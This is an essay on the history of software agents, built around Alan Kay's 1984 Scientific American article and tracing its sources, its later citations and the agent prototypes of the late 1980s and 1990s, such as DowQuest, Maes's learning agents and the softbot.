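# Alan Kay's 1984 forecast of software agents

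## What Kay's 1984 article said about agents

A software agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, then works out and carries out the steps itself. In "Computer Software", an article in the September 1984 *Scientific American*, the American computer scientist Alan Kay wrote that such programs, which he called personal agents, would in time give people more power over their computers than tools alone could. He also warned that agents would be clumsy for some time and would disappoint the people who relied on them. Companies now sell agents built on large language models to the general public. People cite Kay's article to show that someone foresaw these agents, but how much he foresaw depends on the wording of a few paragraphs.

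Kay became known in the 1970s at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where his group worked on personal computers that children could program. The Computer History Museum's short profile, *Alan Kay*, also lists him as chief scientist of the video-game company Atari and as an Apple Fellow. Müller-Prove's bibliography, *Alan Kay Media Center*, dates Kay's move from Atari to Apple to 1984, the year of the article.

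"Computer Software" opened a single-topic issue of *Scientific American* (Volume 251, Issue 3, 1984). Nine more articles followed, including Niklaus Wirth's on data structures, Terry Winograd's on human language and Douglas Lenat's on intelligent systems. Kay's eight-page article was the overview. Agents take up only a few paragraphs near the end, and most of the rest is about software as a material that people shape, much as a potter shapes clay. Müller-Prove excerpts the line "To understand clay is not to understand the pot."

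### The user illusion and the spreadsheet

Kay began his discussion of agents with the user interface. He wrote that designers used to leave the interface until last but now started with it, because for users, what they see and touch is the computer. He and his colleagues at PARC used the term *user illusion* for the simplified picture a user forms of what the computer is doing and will do next. The picture is wrong in nearly every detail. For example, dragging a document into a folder on the screen moves no paper, and may not even move the data on the disk. This does no harm as long as the user can predict what the computer will do, so the designer's task is to keep the screen and the machine's behaviour consistent with the picture.

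The spreadsheet was Kay's example of how much power an ordinary person can get from software that does this well. Every cell holds a rule for working out its own value, which may be a plain number or arithmetic on other cells. When the user changes a value, the program immediately recalculates and displays all the cells that depend on it. In a shop's budget, for example, one cell might hold the rent, another might add up the costs, and a third might subtract the costs from the sales to get the profit. If the shopkeeper enters a higher rent, the profit drops. The shopkeeper has in effect written a small program without having to think of it as one, and the same empty grid could also be used for a tax return or a physics exercise.

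Kay used the term *direct leverage* for the power people gain from using software as a tool, or as a kit for making tools. The user sets the rules and sees the results. *Indirect leverage* was his term for the power people gain from software that acts as an agent for their purposes. A shopkeeper using a spreadsheet has to know which sum to set up, but with a good agent would only have to know the goal, such as finding a cheaper supplier, and could leave the operations to the program. Kay expected indirect leverage to be the stronger kind "in the future", and his reputation for predicting agents comes from that sentence.

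### What the agents were for

Kay took his description of an agent from John McCarthy and Oliver Selfridge, two founders of artificial intelligence. He reported that they had in mind a system that would take a goal, carry out the details of the necessary computer operations, and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck. He called this a "soft robot" that lives and works inside the computer's world.

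The jobs Kay proposed for an agent all involved finding information. Computer networks already gave access to hundreds of retrieval systems, each with its own obscure procedures, and hardly anybody could learn them all. A *librarian agent* might navigate these databases for the user. An agent that presented them all as one large system would be better still, but Kay called that "a remarkably hard problem". He also wrote that a *go-fer* "would be most welcome". This agent would search day and night for things that matched its user's known interests and present them as a personal magazine.

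The difficulty of the single large system is the only technical obstacle Kay noted. A few articles later, Michael Lesk wrote about software for managing information, and according to Scientific American's summary of his article, such software must reflect the structure of both the database and the storage medium. If that is right, a software librarian need only learn how each collection is organized, as a human librarian does. A program that hides the differences between collections has a harder job, because it has to find one structure that fits them all, including collections whose makers never thought about each other and used the same word for different things.

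Kay then warned that agents would not be very competent "for some time", and that users would be disappointed when the apparent intelligence fell short. He based this warning on the user illusion, the picture of the program in the user's head. With a spreadsheet, that picture is modest and the program matches it. An agent that takes requests and answers in human terms suggests something much grander, a mind that understands. The user then predicts what the program will do by asking what a sensible person would do, and the predictions fail. Kay admitted that agents break several rules of good interface design for this reason. He blamed the same problem for the failure of most attempts to let people converse with computers in plain English, which had worked only where the subject was so narrow that little could be ambiguous. The summary of Winograd's article in the same issue also describes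 attempts to have computers deal with meaning as "vexed by ambiguity".

The early 1980s had plenty of examples of the gap Kay worried about between what a program seems to promise and what it can do. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who also wrote for the 1984 issue, described one in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). When he visited a leading university AI group in those years, its members told him they had a system for translating stories from Spanish into English. He asked if he could try it with a few words, and they said it worked only with stories. They then said it needed a particular kind of story, and after more questions he learned that it translated only one. Wolfram was suspicious of the field and told this anecdote forty years later, and the system was a laboratory demonstration that nobody was trying to use for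 daily work.

### Designer jeans, and three things Kay did not expect

The artificial intelligence that a company could buy in 1984 was the *expert system*, a program that works in a narrow field by applying hand-written rules taken from specialists. A medical one might contain hundreds of rules of the form "if the patient has this symptom and the laboratory reports that result, suspect this infection". Expert systems could do well inside their field, but they tended to fail on problems that their builders had not foreseen, and getting the rules from the specialists took a great deal of work.

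Kay called expert systems the "designer jeans" of computer science. The joke is that designer jeans are still just jeans, with a label that customers pay extra for. The artificial intelligence label sold well at the time. Johnson (1984), in *Machinery of the Mind*, described the exhibition hall at that year's convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were demonstrating some of the field's first commercial products. The visitors included McCarthy, whose idea of an agent Kay had relayed. Wolfram recalled that the investors in his first company had pushed it to take the name Inference Corporation, with an arrow from formal logic as its logo.

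Behind the joke was a more serious doubt, about whether the techniques in fashion led anywhere. Kay named three advances in machine mentality and gave all of them very low probabilities "for the near future":

- that people would build an adult human mentality;
- that people would build an infant mentality and bring it up;
- that the AI techniques of 1984 would turn out to contain the seeds of an architecture that can learn competence.

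Kay expected somewhat intelligent, useful systems to come first, followed by the discovery that existing techniques held such seeds. That discovery would probably come before either of the built mentalities. This order leaves room for agents in a passage that would otherwise look like a forecast against them. A librarian or a go-fer needs no human mind, adult or infant, so it could be one of the systems Kay expected first.

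The last article in the issue was much more hopeful about what AI could do with existing means. Lenat (1984), in *Computer Software for Intelligent Systems*, argued that the key to intelligent problem solving is to reduce random search, and that programs must do this using the same "sources of power" as people. In Wolfram's account of what that meant in practice, the programmer writes down knowledge about the world as statements of logic, and the machine combines them to reach conclusions. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the program also needs heuristics, rules of thumb for guessing where to look and what to skip. Lenat had built a program called EURISKO that contained many heuristics, including some for making new ones.

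Kay and Lenat therefore judged the same techniques differently. In 1984, a program that improved its own rules of thumb was about the best candidate for an architecture that learns competence, and Kay thought it very unlikely that any such candidate would succeed soon. Lenat took the opposite view and acted on it on a large scale. That year his project CYC, an attempt to write down common sense as statements of logic, became a flagship of a research consortium in Austin, Texas, which according to Wolfram expected to devote a few thousand person-years to it. The two men differed less over agents themselves, since Kay's librarian could be useful with rather little information about the world, provided that it had information about its databases and asked for help when it was stuck.

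### Forecasts, wishes and warnings

Kay's passage on agents mixes predictions with his own wishes and what other people had wanted, and later readers tend not to distinguish them. Separating them gives six claims that someone could check.

| Claim | Kay's time phrase | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agents will give stronger leverage than tools do | "in the future" | Forecast |
| An agent takes a goal, does the details and asks for advice when stuck | none | Report of McCarthy's and Selfridge's aim |
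| A librarian agent threads its way between databases | none | Wish, put as a possibility |
| Presenting all databases as one system is "a remarkably hard problem" | none | Warning about difficulty |
| A 24-hour go-fer "would be most welcome" | none | Wish |
| Agents will not be very competent, and will disappoint users when their apparent intelligence falls short | "for some time" | Forecast and warning |

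Kay forecast that agents would be bad at first and powerful later. The librarian and the go-fer are the most vivid parts of the passage and the easiest to match with later products, but they are not forecasts. Saying that something "would be most welcome" does not predict that anyone will build it.

Kay's go-fer can fairly be read as a proposal. He was a research manager who had just joined a computer company, and describing a desirable program could be the first step towards getting it built. In another piece of 1984, *Inventing the Future*, he wrote that the future "is something that we can decide", according to the quotation collection *Alan Kay*, which is a weak source. Kay arguably never drew a sharp line between wish and forecast, but the go-fer is still not a prediction, because events do not refute a proposal that nobody takes up.

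The agent in Kay's 1984 article gets its goal from a person and comes back to that person when it is stuck, and Kay valued it because it extended its user's will. People who cite the article often write that he predicted autonomous agents, but "autonomous" is too strong, or at least too loose. The go-fer comes nearest to autonomy, since it works around the clock without anyone watching, but it works from interests the user already has. It brings back something to read, and does not buy anything or answer anyone's letters.

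Kay went further in a 1991 *Scientific American* article, quoted by Müller-Prove, which described agents that would take on their owner's goals, confer with the owner about strategy and, by reasoning, "fabricate goals of their own". A program that invents its own goals may pursue something its owner never asked for, whereas the agent Kay described in 1984 could at worst carry out a request badly. The source for Kay's forecast of agents that create their own goals is therefore the 1991 article.

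### The trouble with "in the future"

Kay gave no dates, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. If agents had not outdone tools by 1994, or by 2004, a defender could reply that they still might. His warning is also hard to test, because "for some time" could mean five years or forty. Together, the two claims fit any outcome, since the warning holds for as long as agents are poor and the forecast comes true whenever they become good.

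Kay's sentence on leverage has no probability or deadline, so it cannot be graded with the Brier score, the usual measure for forecasters. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster who gives 70 percent to an event by the end of 1993 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens by then and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

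Kay's forecasts about the three unlikely developments are a little easier to score, because "very low" and "near" roughly indicate a probability and a time frame. If a reader takes them to mean a 5 percent chance within ten years, and none of the three has appeared by 1994, Kay scores 0.0025 on each, which is close to perfect. But the reader has supplied both numbers. On this reading, too, Kay said nothing about what would happen after 1994, so an advance in the 2020s would not affect his score.

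Steve Jobs of Apple was more definite than Kay about when agents would arrive. In an interview with *Access* magazine the same year, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Jobs described computers as tools that would next become agents, and said that the agent would start to mature "in the late '80s, early '90s". "Start to mature" is imprecise, but a critic in 1995 could have checked the forecast against what had happened. Jobs also said it would be as if there were "a little person inside that box" who anticipates what you want. Kay had reason to fear this picture of the agent because, by his argument, a user illusion that promised so much would disappoint people all the more if the program fell short of it.

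The claims in Kay's passage that don't depend on dates can still be tested. In any year, researchers can compare how much people get done with the agents then available and with tools. Kay's warning about disappointment applies to users who think a program is smarter than it is, so researchers can look for such users and see how they reacted. They can also observe whether an agent in difficulty asks for advice or blunders on. Kay also expected useful, somewhat intelligent programs to come before an adult human mentality, and he would have been wrong if somebody had built the latter first, whatever the year.

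## Where the idea came from and who took it up

In his 1984 article, Kay wrote that the idea of an agent began with John McCarthy in the mid-1950s and that Oliver Selfridge coined the term a few years later, when both men were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papers from the time broadly support this account. But the program McCarthy proposed was not much like a librarian or a go-fer, and an imaginary assistant from 1968 that shared Selfridge's first name is a closer match.

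### From the Advice Taker to OLIVER

McCarthy described the *Advice Taker* in "Programs with Common Sense", a paper he gave at a conference in Teddington, England, in late 1958. The program would store facts as sentences in a formal language and deduce what followed from them. In McCarthy's example, somebody sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has separate statements that the desk and the car are both at home, that one can walk from the desk to the car, and that one can drive from home to the airport. From these it should deduce a plan to walk to the car and then drive to the airport. If the program did badly, its user could improve it by adding statements, without rewriting the program.

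McCarthy's Advice Taker included the goal and the advice in Kay's description of an agent, but not the rest. It was a proposal about reasoning and did not involve networks, databases or running errands for a particular person. Yet Kay (1990), in *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series*, recorded for a television history of computing, remembered it as a search assistant. He said McCarthy expected networks to connect everyone to huge "information utilities" and thought people would need an agent there, "not maybe as smart as us, but an expert in finding things".

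Kay seems to have combined two of McCarthy's proposals. The utilities come from McCarthy's campaign for time-sharing, in which many people use one large computer at once. That campaign led him to suggest in a 1961 lecture that computing might become a public utility like the telephone. McCarthy may have combined the two ideas in conversation, and Kay could have heard this when he spent some time at McCarthy's Stanford laboratory around 1970. If Kay combined them himself, he contributed more to the idea of the librarian agent than he acknowledged.

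Selfridge's best-known paper, "Pandemonium", comes from the same Teddington conference. It describes a pattern-recognition program in which many small "demons" each look for one feature and shout when they find it, and a demon above them picks the loudest. These demons work for the program and don't interact with its user, so the paper is weaker evidence of Selfridge's part in the personal agent than "The Computer as a Communication Device", a 1968 article by J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor. Both men had run the US Defense Department office that funded much of the country's computer research. Their article described an assistant called OLIVER, for "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", and said that the name honoured Selfridge as the originator of the concept.

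OLIVER would run in the network and act for its owner. It would handle minor matters and, when told to, keep notes on what its owner read and bought. It would also keep track of who the owner's friends were, whose requests came first and who was allowed to see which files. The owner would program some of this, and OLIVER would learn some on the job. The go-fer had a smaller job, which was only to bring back things to read. Kay very probably knew of OLIVER. He had been a graduate student in the research community that Licklider and Taylor funded, and in the 1990 interview he described how Taylor went on to recruit the best of that community for PARC.

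In *The Architecture Machine* (1970), Nicholas Negroponte of MIT imagined a computer that would work with one architect so long and in such close conversation that it would learn the architect's habits and be able to argue about a design. He had in mind a design partner rather than an assistant sent on errands, but like Licklider and Taylor, he thought the machine should get to know its user.

By 1984 the idea of handing computer work to a program that knows what its user wants was at least sixteen years old. Kay added the comparison with the spreadsheet and the warning, though Joseph Weizenbaum had anticipated the warning. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed to see users treat it as if it understood them, and in 1976 he published a book against such confusions. Kay turned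 Weizenbaum's moral concern into a problem of interface design.

### A newspaper that may already have existed

With the go-fer, Kay may have been describing something he had already seen. In the 1990 interview he talked about an agent that works all night, goes through dozens of news sources and has ready at breakfast the newspaper its user would most like to read. Its headlines would mix world news with personal items, such as new fighting in Afghanistan and the cancellation of the user's three o'clock meeting. He added that an agent like this "was built about ten years ago". It had not needed much intelligence, because its strength was working around the clock while its owner did something else.

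Kay's figure of ten years, counted back from July 1990, dates the system to 1980, four years before the article. He was giving a round number from memory, but even if the true figure was six years, the system would be as old as the go-fer. He did not name the system, but the most likely candidate is NewsPeek, a personalized electronic newspaper from Negroponte's group at MIT. Its starting date is uncertain, so it could have been the model for the go-fer if work on it began in 1981, but not if work began in 1985.

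Kay had links with the group. *The Media Lab*, Brand's book about the laboratory that grew out of the group, names him among the people Negroponte was gathering there. The two men already knew each other, since Negroponte had suggested the wristwatch, one of three forms that Kay and his colleagues considered for the Dynabook, Kay's portable computer of the late 1960s and 1970s.

If the prototype did come first, Kay deserves less credit for foresight about the go-fer. He would then have been saying that something a few researchers had already tried would be good for everyone to have. He was in a good position to know that it could be done, and with rather little intelligence, which may be why he sounded more comfortable about the go-fer than about the single large database.

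### From leverage to management

Kay returned to agents several times in the next few years, and readers who credit the 1984 article with a theory of agents are often remembering these later accounts. *User Interface* (Kay, 1989), which appeared in 1990 in a book on interface design edited by Brenda Laurel, says that people use computers to communicate with themselves, their tools, other people and, increasingly, their agents. The agents would act "as guide, as coach, and as amanuensis", an old word for someone who takes dictation.

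Kay gave a fuller argument in the television interview. He said that people have extended themselves both by using tools and by getting other people to take on their goals. On the second, he cited the historian Lewis Mumford, who held that for most of history the moving parts of humanity's machinery were human beings. A person watches a tool while manipulating it, whereas an agent watches the person, who manages it. This is the contrast between *direct manipulation*, in which the user works on visible objects and starts and watches each step, and *indirect management*, in which the user gives goals to agents and supervises them.

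Agents in this sense need not be clever. Kay's examples included a sheepdog and a thermostat, which takes on the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. When the interviewer suggested that an agent must contain some artificial intelligence, Kay offered "flexible competence" as a less loaded term.

In the interview Kay also explained why agents would come, which the 1984 article had barely done. Cheap chips had brought computers to non-experts, which created demand for windows and icons, and networks would similarly create demand for agents. Users cannot point at "a trillion objects scattered all over the world", most of which they have never heard of, so agents would have to search for them day and night. Kay expected people to have ten, fifteen, twenty or more little agents, many of them not particularly intelligent.

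This forecast is less likely to disappoint than the one from 1984, because a program that does one small job gives its user little reason to imagine a mind behind it. That follows from Kay's earlier argument about the user illusion, though he did not make the connection in the interview. His view of artificial intelligence in general had not changed much. He said the field was still very far from mimicking human intelligence, and compared an expert system to an island surrounded by cliffs, because it fails completely just outside its subject. He called Lenat's CYC one of his favourite projects, mainly for the ideas it would produce along the way, and thought it mattered much less whether it ever reached its goal.

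In his 1990 essay, Kay also discussed why anybody would let an agent act for them, which he had not done in the 1984 article. According to Parry's summary in *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, a blog post about present-day AI assistants, Kay thought people would want to know first whether they could trust an agent and only then how powerful it was, so it would have to explain itself well. Kay also expected agents to spread quickly into work where mistakes are easy to undo, and slowly into other work.

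This forecast is better than any in the 1984 passage because it compares how quickly two things happen, so it can be proved wrong even though it gives no date. Kay would have been wrong if people had let agents make irreversible payments long before they let them sort files. Parry thinks events have proved the forecast right. Whether or not they have, it comes from the essay, not the 1984 passage. Agents that form their own goals appeared even later, in Kay's 1991 *Scientific American* article, which was mostly about computers and networks in schools.

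### The Knowledge Navigator

More people probably encountered the idea of an agent in Apple's 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator* than in anything Kay wrote. The film runs for five and a half minutes and shows a professor at home talking to a computer that opens like a book. His assistant, a simulated man in a bow tie who appears in a corner of the screen, easily follows ordinary conversation. He reads out the professor's messages, finds research articles and handles telephone calls.

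Kay was an Apple Fellow at the time, and John Sculley, the chief executive who promoted the film, has named him as a source of its ideas. It is less clear how much of the script came from Kay. According to the retrospective *ixd blast from the past 5 knowledge navigator*, the film surprised an industry that had made nothing similar for at least a generation, and Microsoft and Sun Microsystems later produced their own vision films. The collection *HCI Vision Videos* (2008) lists three more from Apple by 1989 and one from Hewlett-Packard.

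Apple's film *Knowledge Navigator* showed the public an assistant with a face, a voice and perfect understanding. Kay had warned three years earlier that early agents could not live up to this user illusion, but the film left the warning out. A promotional film has no reason to dwell on how badly the product will work at first, but a designer who took the idea from it would have picked up the ambition without Kay's caution.

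Alby's *Agents*, part of a student thesis, tells the history of agents without Kay. Alby goes straight from McCarthy's Advice Taker to the film *Knowledge Navigator* and says that nobody had pursued the concept in between. OLIVER is a counterexample, and the thesis also misdates the film to 1989. It is still a fair example of how the story reached people who had not read the 1984 article.

### What researchers cited Kay for

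Researchers cited Kay for quite different purposes. Crowston and Malone (1988), in *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work*, cited him for the term "agent", noting that viewing computers as agents was not a new idea and that Kay in 1984 and others had used the term this way for years. They named two theories as the basis for their own work, neither of which came from Kay.

One was a view of organizations as groups of people and machines that process information and pass messages. The other was the economic theory of agency, in which a principal depends on an agent to get something done. The agent knows things the principal does not and may have different interests, so the principal has to spend money on monitoring or incentives. Crowston and Malone argued that computers could lower these costs because they have no interests of their own.

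The theory also led them to practical rules that the 1984 article lacks. The principal should control the agent and be able to inspect and change its rules. The person using an agent should usually be its principal, because otherwise an employer could use the agent to control employees. People should also deliver some messages themselves. A professor would not mind the dean's secretary calling to ask for reviewers' names, but would mind learning of a tenure decision that way.

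One of their examples closely resembles the go-fer. Their research group received a daily feed of *New York Times* articles, and each member could write rules to pick out, say, the film reviews. The feature was part of a system for sorting electronic mail. The group had too much to read, which is enough to explain the feature, so its resemblance to the go-fer does not show that Kay influenced it.

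Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab came closer to taking a design idea from Kay. In "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (1994), she objected that direct manipulation forces users to start every task and monitor every event themselves. A passage quoted in *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes, proposes a complementary style of interaction "which has been referred to as indirect management". Kay's 1990 essay contains the same idea, and Maes listed both the essay and the 1984 article among her references. She also listed Negroponte's 1970 book and work on programming by example, memory-based reasoning and information retrieval, where she looked for techniques.

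Her entry for the 1984 article gives its pages as 191–207, which are the pages of the essay. The article was only eight pages long. The slip is trivial, but it shows how easily even someone who cited both pieces can confuse them.

Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, used Kay's 1990 essay to explain why anyone would want an agent. They quoted his argument that nobody wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks, and that "we want to indirectly manage agents, not directly manipulate objects". They also included a passage in which Negroponte compared looking after computer files to making a bed, which he could do but would gladly leave to someone else. They drew on four other works, none by Kay, for the properties that make a program an agent, and built their own program on research into automatic planning.

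Jeffrey Bradshaw's introduction to the 1997 collection *Software Agents* quotes Kay's 1984 sentences on McCarthy and Selfridge as an account of how the field began. This is the clearest case of a later work that depends on the 1984 article in particular. The introduction also passed Kay's account on to a new generation of readers, including his claim that Selfridge coined the term "agent". That claim rests largely on Kay's word. Licklider and Taylor credited Selfridge with the concept but called it an OLIVER.

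In the survey *Interface agents*, Middleton (2001) made the strongest claim for Kay's influence. Middleton wrote that the "dream of indirect HCI" (human-computer interaction) shared by Negroponte and Kay combined with Marvin Minsky's ideas on intelligence and led to the new field of agent-based computing in the mid-1990s. Minsky had argued in the 1980s that a mind consists of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. Middleton's order of events is right, but the survey offers no evidence that the dream led to the field.

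### Agents without users

Much of the research on agents in the 1980s had no visible connection with Kay's forecast. People working on *distributed AI* wanted several programs to solve a problem together, for example by combining reports from scattered sensors. In the contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a program with a task to assign announces it to the others. Those that can do the task send bids, and the first program awards it to the best bidder. Both sides of the contract are programs, so the design doesn't need a user illusion.

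Hyacinth Nwana's 1996 survey of software agents traced this line of research to Carl Hewitt's *actors* of the 1970s, which are self-contained parts of a program that work by sending one another messages. Nwana said a second, broader line, which included the personal assistants, began in about 1990, six years after Kay's article and about when his essay came out.

Kay does appear in the older line of research, as a designer of programming languages. Hewitt developed actors after hearing him talk in 1972 about Smalltalk, the language Kay's group at PARC was building. Like a program made of actors, a Smalltalk program consists of objects that exchange messages. Kay may well have done more for agent research with Smalltalk than with his predictions.

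### Recognition and cause

A citation shows that an author knew of a work and thought it worth mentioning, but not what the author would have done without it. If Kay had never written about agents, Crowston and Malone would have left out half a sentence, and Etzioni and Weld could have made their point with Negroponte's bed. Maes would have needed another name for indirect management and perhaps would have put the argument differently, but it isn't obvious that any of these researchers would have built a different program.

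People can also be influenced by an article without citing it. Film-makers and product designers do not publish reference lists, and Kay worked among such people at Apple for years. Stronger evidence would be a memoir or design note from the time saying that the 1984 article started a project. Of the material in these papers, Crowston and Malone's statement of their theoretical bases comes closest, and it points to economics.

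The influence of the article itself is even harder to isolate. A student who took up agents in 1992 could have got the idea from the article, the essay, the film or a talk by Kay, and might not have remembered which. When later papers echo Kay, they usually echo his language of management and manipulation, which he had not yet used in 1984. The growth of networks also led people toward the idea. Etzioni and Weld reported that more than 30 million people had access to the Internet by 1995, and there was so much to search that someone would have proposed a program to do it even without Kay.

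Kay did not care much about who had an idea first. In the 1990 essay he recalled spending a weekend on a simpler way of editing text, then coming in to show it off and finding that his colleague Larry Tesler already had the same idea working in an editor, on a suggestion from someone else. Kay wrote, "So much for creativity and invention when ideas are in the air."

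## What the agents of the 1990s could do

Kay had warned that agents would disappoint people "for some time", and by 1990 researchers at Apple had evidence of this disappointment. Erickson and Salomon (1991), in *Designing a Desktop Information System*, described the first phase of a project to give office workers access to large remote databases. They interviewed and observed professional searchers, people who used online sources in their jobs, and accountants who worked mostly from paper. They also studied DowQuest, a commercial search service that covered about six months of articles from over 350 news sources.

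Users had to start every search themselves, so DowQuest was not quite an agent. But they could type a request in plain English and leave the rest to the program, which was enough to raise the expectations Kay had worried about.

### Why people gave up on DowQuest

A DowQuest user might type a request for information about the eruption of an Alaskan volcano. DowQuest dropped the common words, searched for the others, and listed the 16 articles that scored highest on a statistical measure of relevance. It did not interpret the sentence's meaning. In a second, more powerful step, the user could mark the good articles, and DowQuest would search again using the most informative words in them.

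New users tended to think the system was intelligent. When the first list contained obviously irrelevant articles, many decided that the system was no good or that there was nothing to find, and gave up before trying the second step. For those who did try it, the new list began with the article they had just marked, because nothing is more similar to an article than itself. They took this to mean that DowQuest had found nothing else, so they did not look further down. Erickson and Salomon pointed out that this would be a reasonable conclusion in a conversation, where a helper who had something new would offer it. It is also the kind of mistake one would expect from Kay's argument about the user illusion.

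It is unclear how common this was. Erickson and Salomon gave no counts, and for both observations they cited a personal communication from five people. Some years later, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson wrote that only a few users gave up after the first list. He thought their reaction was reasonable, because people should reject a spreadsheet that adds incorrectly, and busy people had no reason to expect this program to improve with use. If he was right, people were also disappointed because they were used to tools that either work or are broken, a cause Kay had not mentioned.

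The interviews also showed what a librarian agent would have to know. The professional searchers spent a remarkable amount of their weekly meeting telling each other which databases were new, how good and current they were, and what they cost. Ordinary users knew little of this but often had strong opinions about particular sources. Erickson and Salomon therefore expected them to object to a system that chose databases for them, which means a librarian agent could annoy its user even when it chose well.

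### Reporters and a newspaper

The prototype that followed was close to Kay's go-fer. The user filled in a form to give a "reporter" an assignment, looked at what came back, and marked the good articles to refine the assignment. A reporter could also run by itself at regular intervals. Each reporter had a column in a personal newspaper, and the reporters that had found the most appeared on the front page. If a column began to stray from its subject, the user could go from the newspaper to the reporter and correct it.

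Erickson and Salomon chose the reporter partly to lower expectations. They suggested that a human figure might usefully represent ignorance as well as intelligence, because people expect a new reporter to misunderstand an assignment and do better next time. This directly addressed the problem Kay had raised, in a way he had not considered in 1984. But they had not yet tested the prototype with the accountants it was for, and they said they could not tell whether it would succeed.

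The company's quality controllers looked through the accountants' clipping files to check that they were keeping up with their clients and industry. If a program filled the files, the accountants would need to add notes to show that somebody had read the clippings, a need that Kay's article did not suggest.

### Agents that learned by watching

DowQuest started each search with no information about its user. At MIT, Pattie Maes and her students built agents that collected this information by recording what the user did. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) objected to the two usual methods, which relied on rules written by either users or specialists. Users who wrote their own rules had to recognize where an agent could help, program the agent and keep it up to date. Having specialists write the rules took an enormous amount of work, and the resulting agent did not adapt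 to each person's habits. An agent that learned from its user avoided both problems, provided that the work was repetitive and that people did it in different ways.

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, described the calendar version. Whenever the user answered an invitation, the agent stored the answer with 32 details of the situation, such as who had called the meeting and how full the week was. When a new invitation came, the agent calculated its distance from each stored one, a measure of how different the two were, giving more weight to details that had gone with particular answers in the past. It then took the five nearest cases and scored each possible answer by summing 1/distance over the cases in which the user had given that answer. It predicted the answer with the highest score.

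The agent also calculated its confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted answer, and d₂ is the distance to the nearest case with a different answer. Of the five cases, counting only those within a fixed maximum distance, n₁ have the predicted answer and n₂ have a different one. A negative result counts as zero.

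The user set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested an answer, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it sent the answer without asking. Below both it stayed silent unless the user asked for its guess. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9:

- The user accepted four similar meetings, at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5, and declined one at distance 6. The confidence is (1 − (2/4)/(6/1)) × 5/5 = 0.92, so the agent accepts the invitation.
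- The user accepted three, at distances 3, 4 and 5, and declined one at 6, and the fifth case is too far away to count. The confidence is (1 − (3/3)/(6/1)) × 4/5 = 0.67, so the agent suggests accepting.
- The user accepted two, at distances 3 and 5, and declined one at 4, and the other two are too far away. The confidence is (1 − (3/2)/(4/1)) × 3/5 = 0.38, so the agent stays silent.

To choose sensible thresholds, users had to see how often the agent had been right at each confidence level, because a confidence of 0.92 does not mean that it is right 92 percent of the time. Kozierok and Maes planned to graph this. Users could set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that were hard to undo, which fits what Kay wrote in 1990 about where people would let agents work first. The agent could also justify a prediction by showing the past cases behind it. After a wrong prediction, it asked whether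 it had misjudged the importance of a person or topic.

### What the tests found

In the published test of the meeting agent, Kozierok and Maes used an invented group of a professor, her director and six students, based mostly on people they knew. They wrote several months of meeting requests and decided how each person would answer. Seven agents then tried to predict the answers. Their first five predictions were essentially random, but errors became much rarer as the cases accumulated. According to Middleton, the agents' confidence settled at 0.8 to 1.0 for correct predictions and 0 to 0.2 for wrong ones, with some stray values. The agents also twice found a time when the whole group could meet. The second of these meeting times suited two people less well, but a check by hand confirmed that no better one existed.

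This shows that the method could find regular habits where they existed. Maes and Kozierok expected the agent to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent, and they had begun trying the calendar agent in their own office.

The mail agent, Maxims, worked with Eudora, an ordinary mail program. According to MIT News, an extra column showed what the agent suggested doing with each message. The trial was small. *Collaborative Interface Agents*, a paper from Maes's group, mentions "several users" who ran the agent on their actual mail. Middleton's survey reports results for many systems but none for Maxims.

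The news agent, NewT, was the closest of the three to a go-fer. Users could have separate agents for topics such as politics and business, and trained them by marking articles as good or bad. Sheth found in *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering* that NewT could meet some of its users' needs for news, mainly the regular and predictable ones. Middleton adds that users liked NewT and found it useful, although matching articles by keywords limited what it could do.

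Other groups measured their agents in different ways, so the results that Middleton collected in 2001 can't be ranked against each other.

| Agent | Job | Result, according to Middleton |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | Learning a user's meeting habits | 47% accuracy on average, too low for automation |
| Open Sesame! | Offering to automate repeated actions | Users followed 2 of 129 suggestions |
| MailCat | Suggesting folders for mail | 60–80% accuracy with one suggestion, 80–98% with three |
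| Margin Notes | Suggesting documents beside a web page | Users followed 6% of suggestions but found the summaries useful |
| WebMate | Compiling a newspaper of web pages | 52% accuracy on average for the top ten pages |

An agent that is right half the time may be worth having if it only makes suggestions, since the user can dismiss a bad one at a glance, but it is useless for accepting meetings on its own. MailCat did much better when it offered three folders and let the user pick. Middleton concluded that agents could make useful suggestions but a person still had to check them.

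In *Intelligent Software* (1995), Maes wrote that the commercial agents of the day "barely justify the name", because most just followed rules that the user had written. She was more hopeful about her own mail agent. In an interview that year, quoted by Elon University, she said she expected it to become a product within about two years. The best-known product of the company she helped found was Firefly, which recommended entertainment such as films.

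### The softbot and Kay's single system

Etzioni and Weld's *softbot*, short for software robot, came closest to the single large system that Kay had called remarkably hard. Users said what they wanted, and the program worked out which Internet services to use and in what order. The goal could be incomplete, as in Middleton's example, "send mail to Mitchell", which doesn't specify who Mitchell is or where to find the address.

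A planner of this kind works backwards from the goal. It has a library that describes what each command needs and what it achieves. In this example, sending the message needs an address. If the program has none, it looks for a command that produces addresses, such as a directory search, and puts it earlier in the plan. If the directory search needs the name of Mitchell's employer, the program has to find that first. The user sees one system, although the plan may use several that were never designed to work together.

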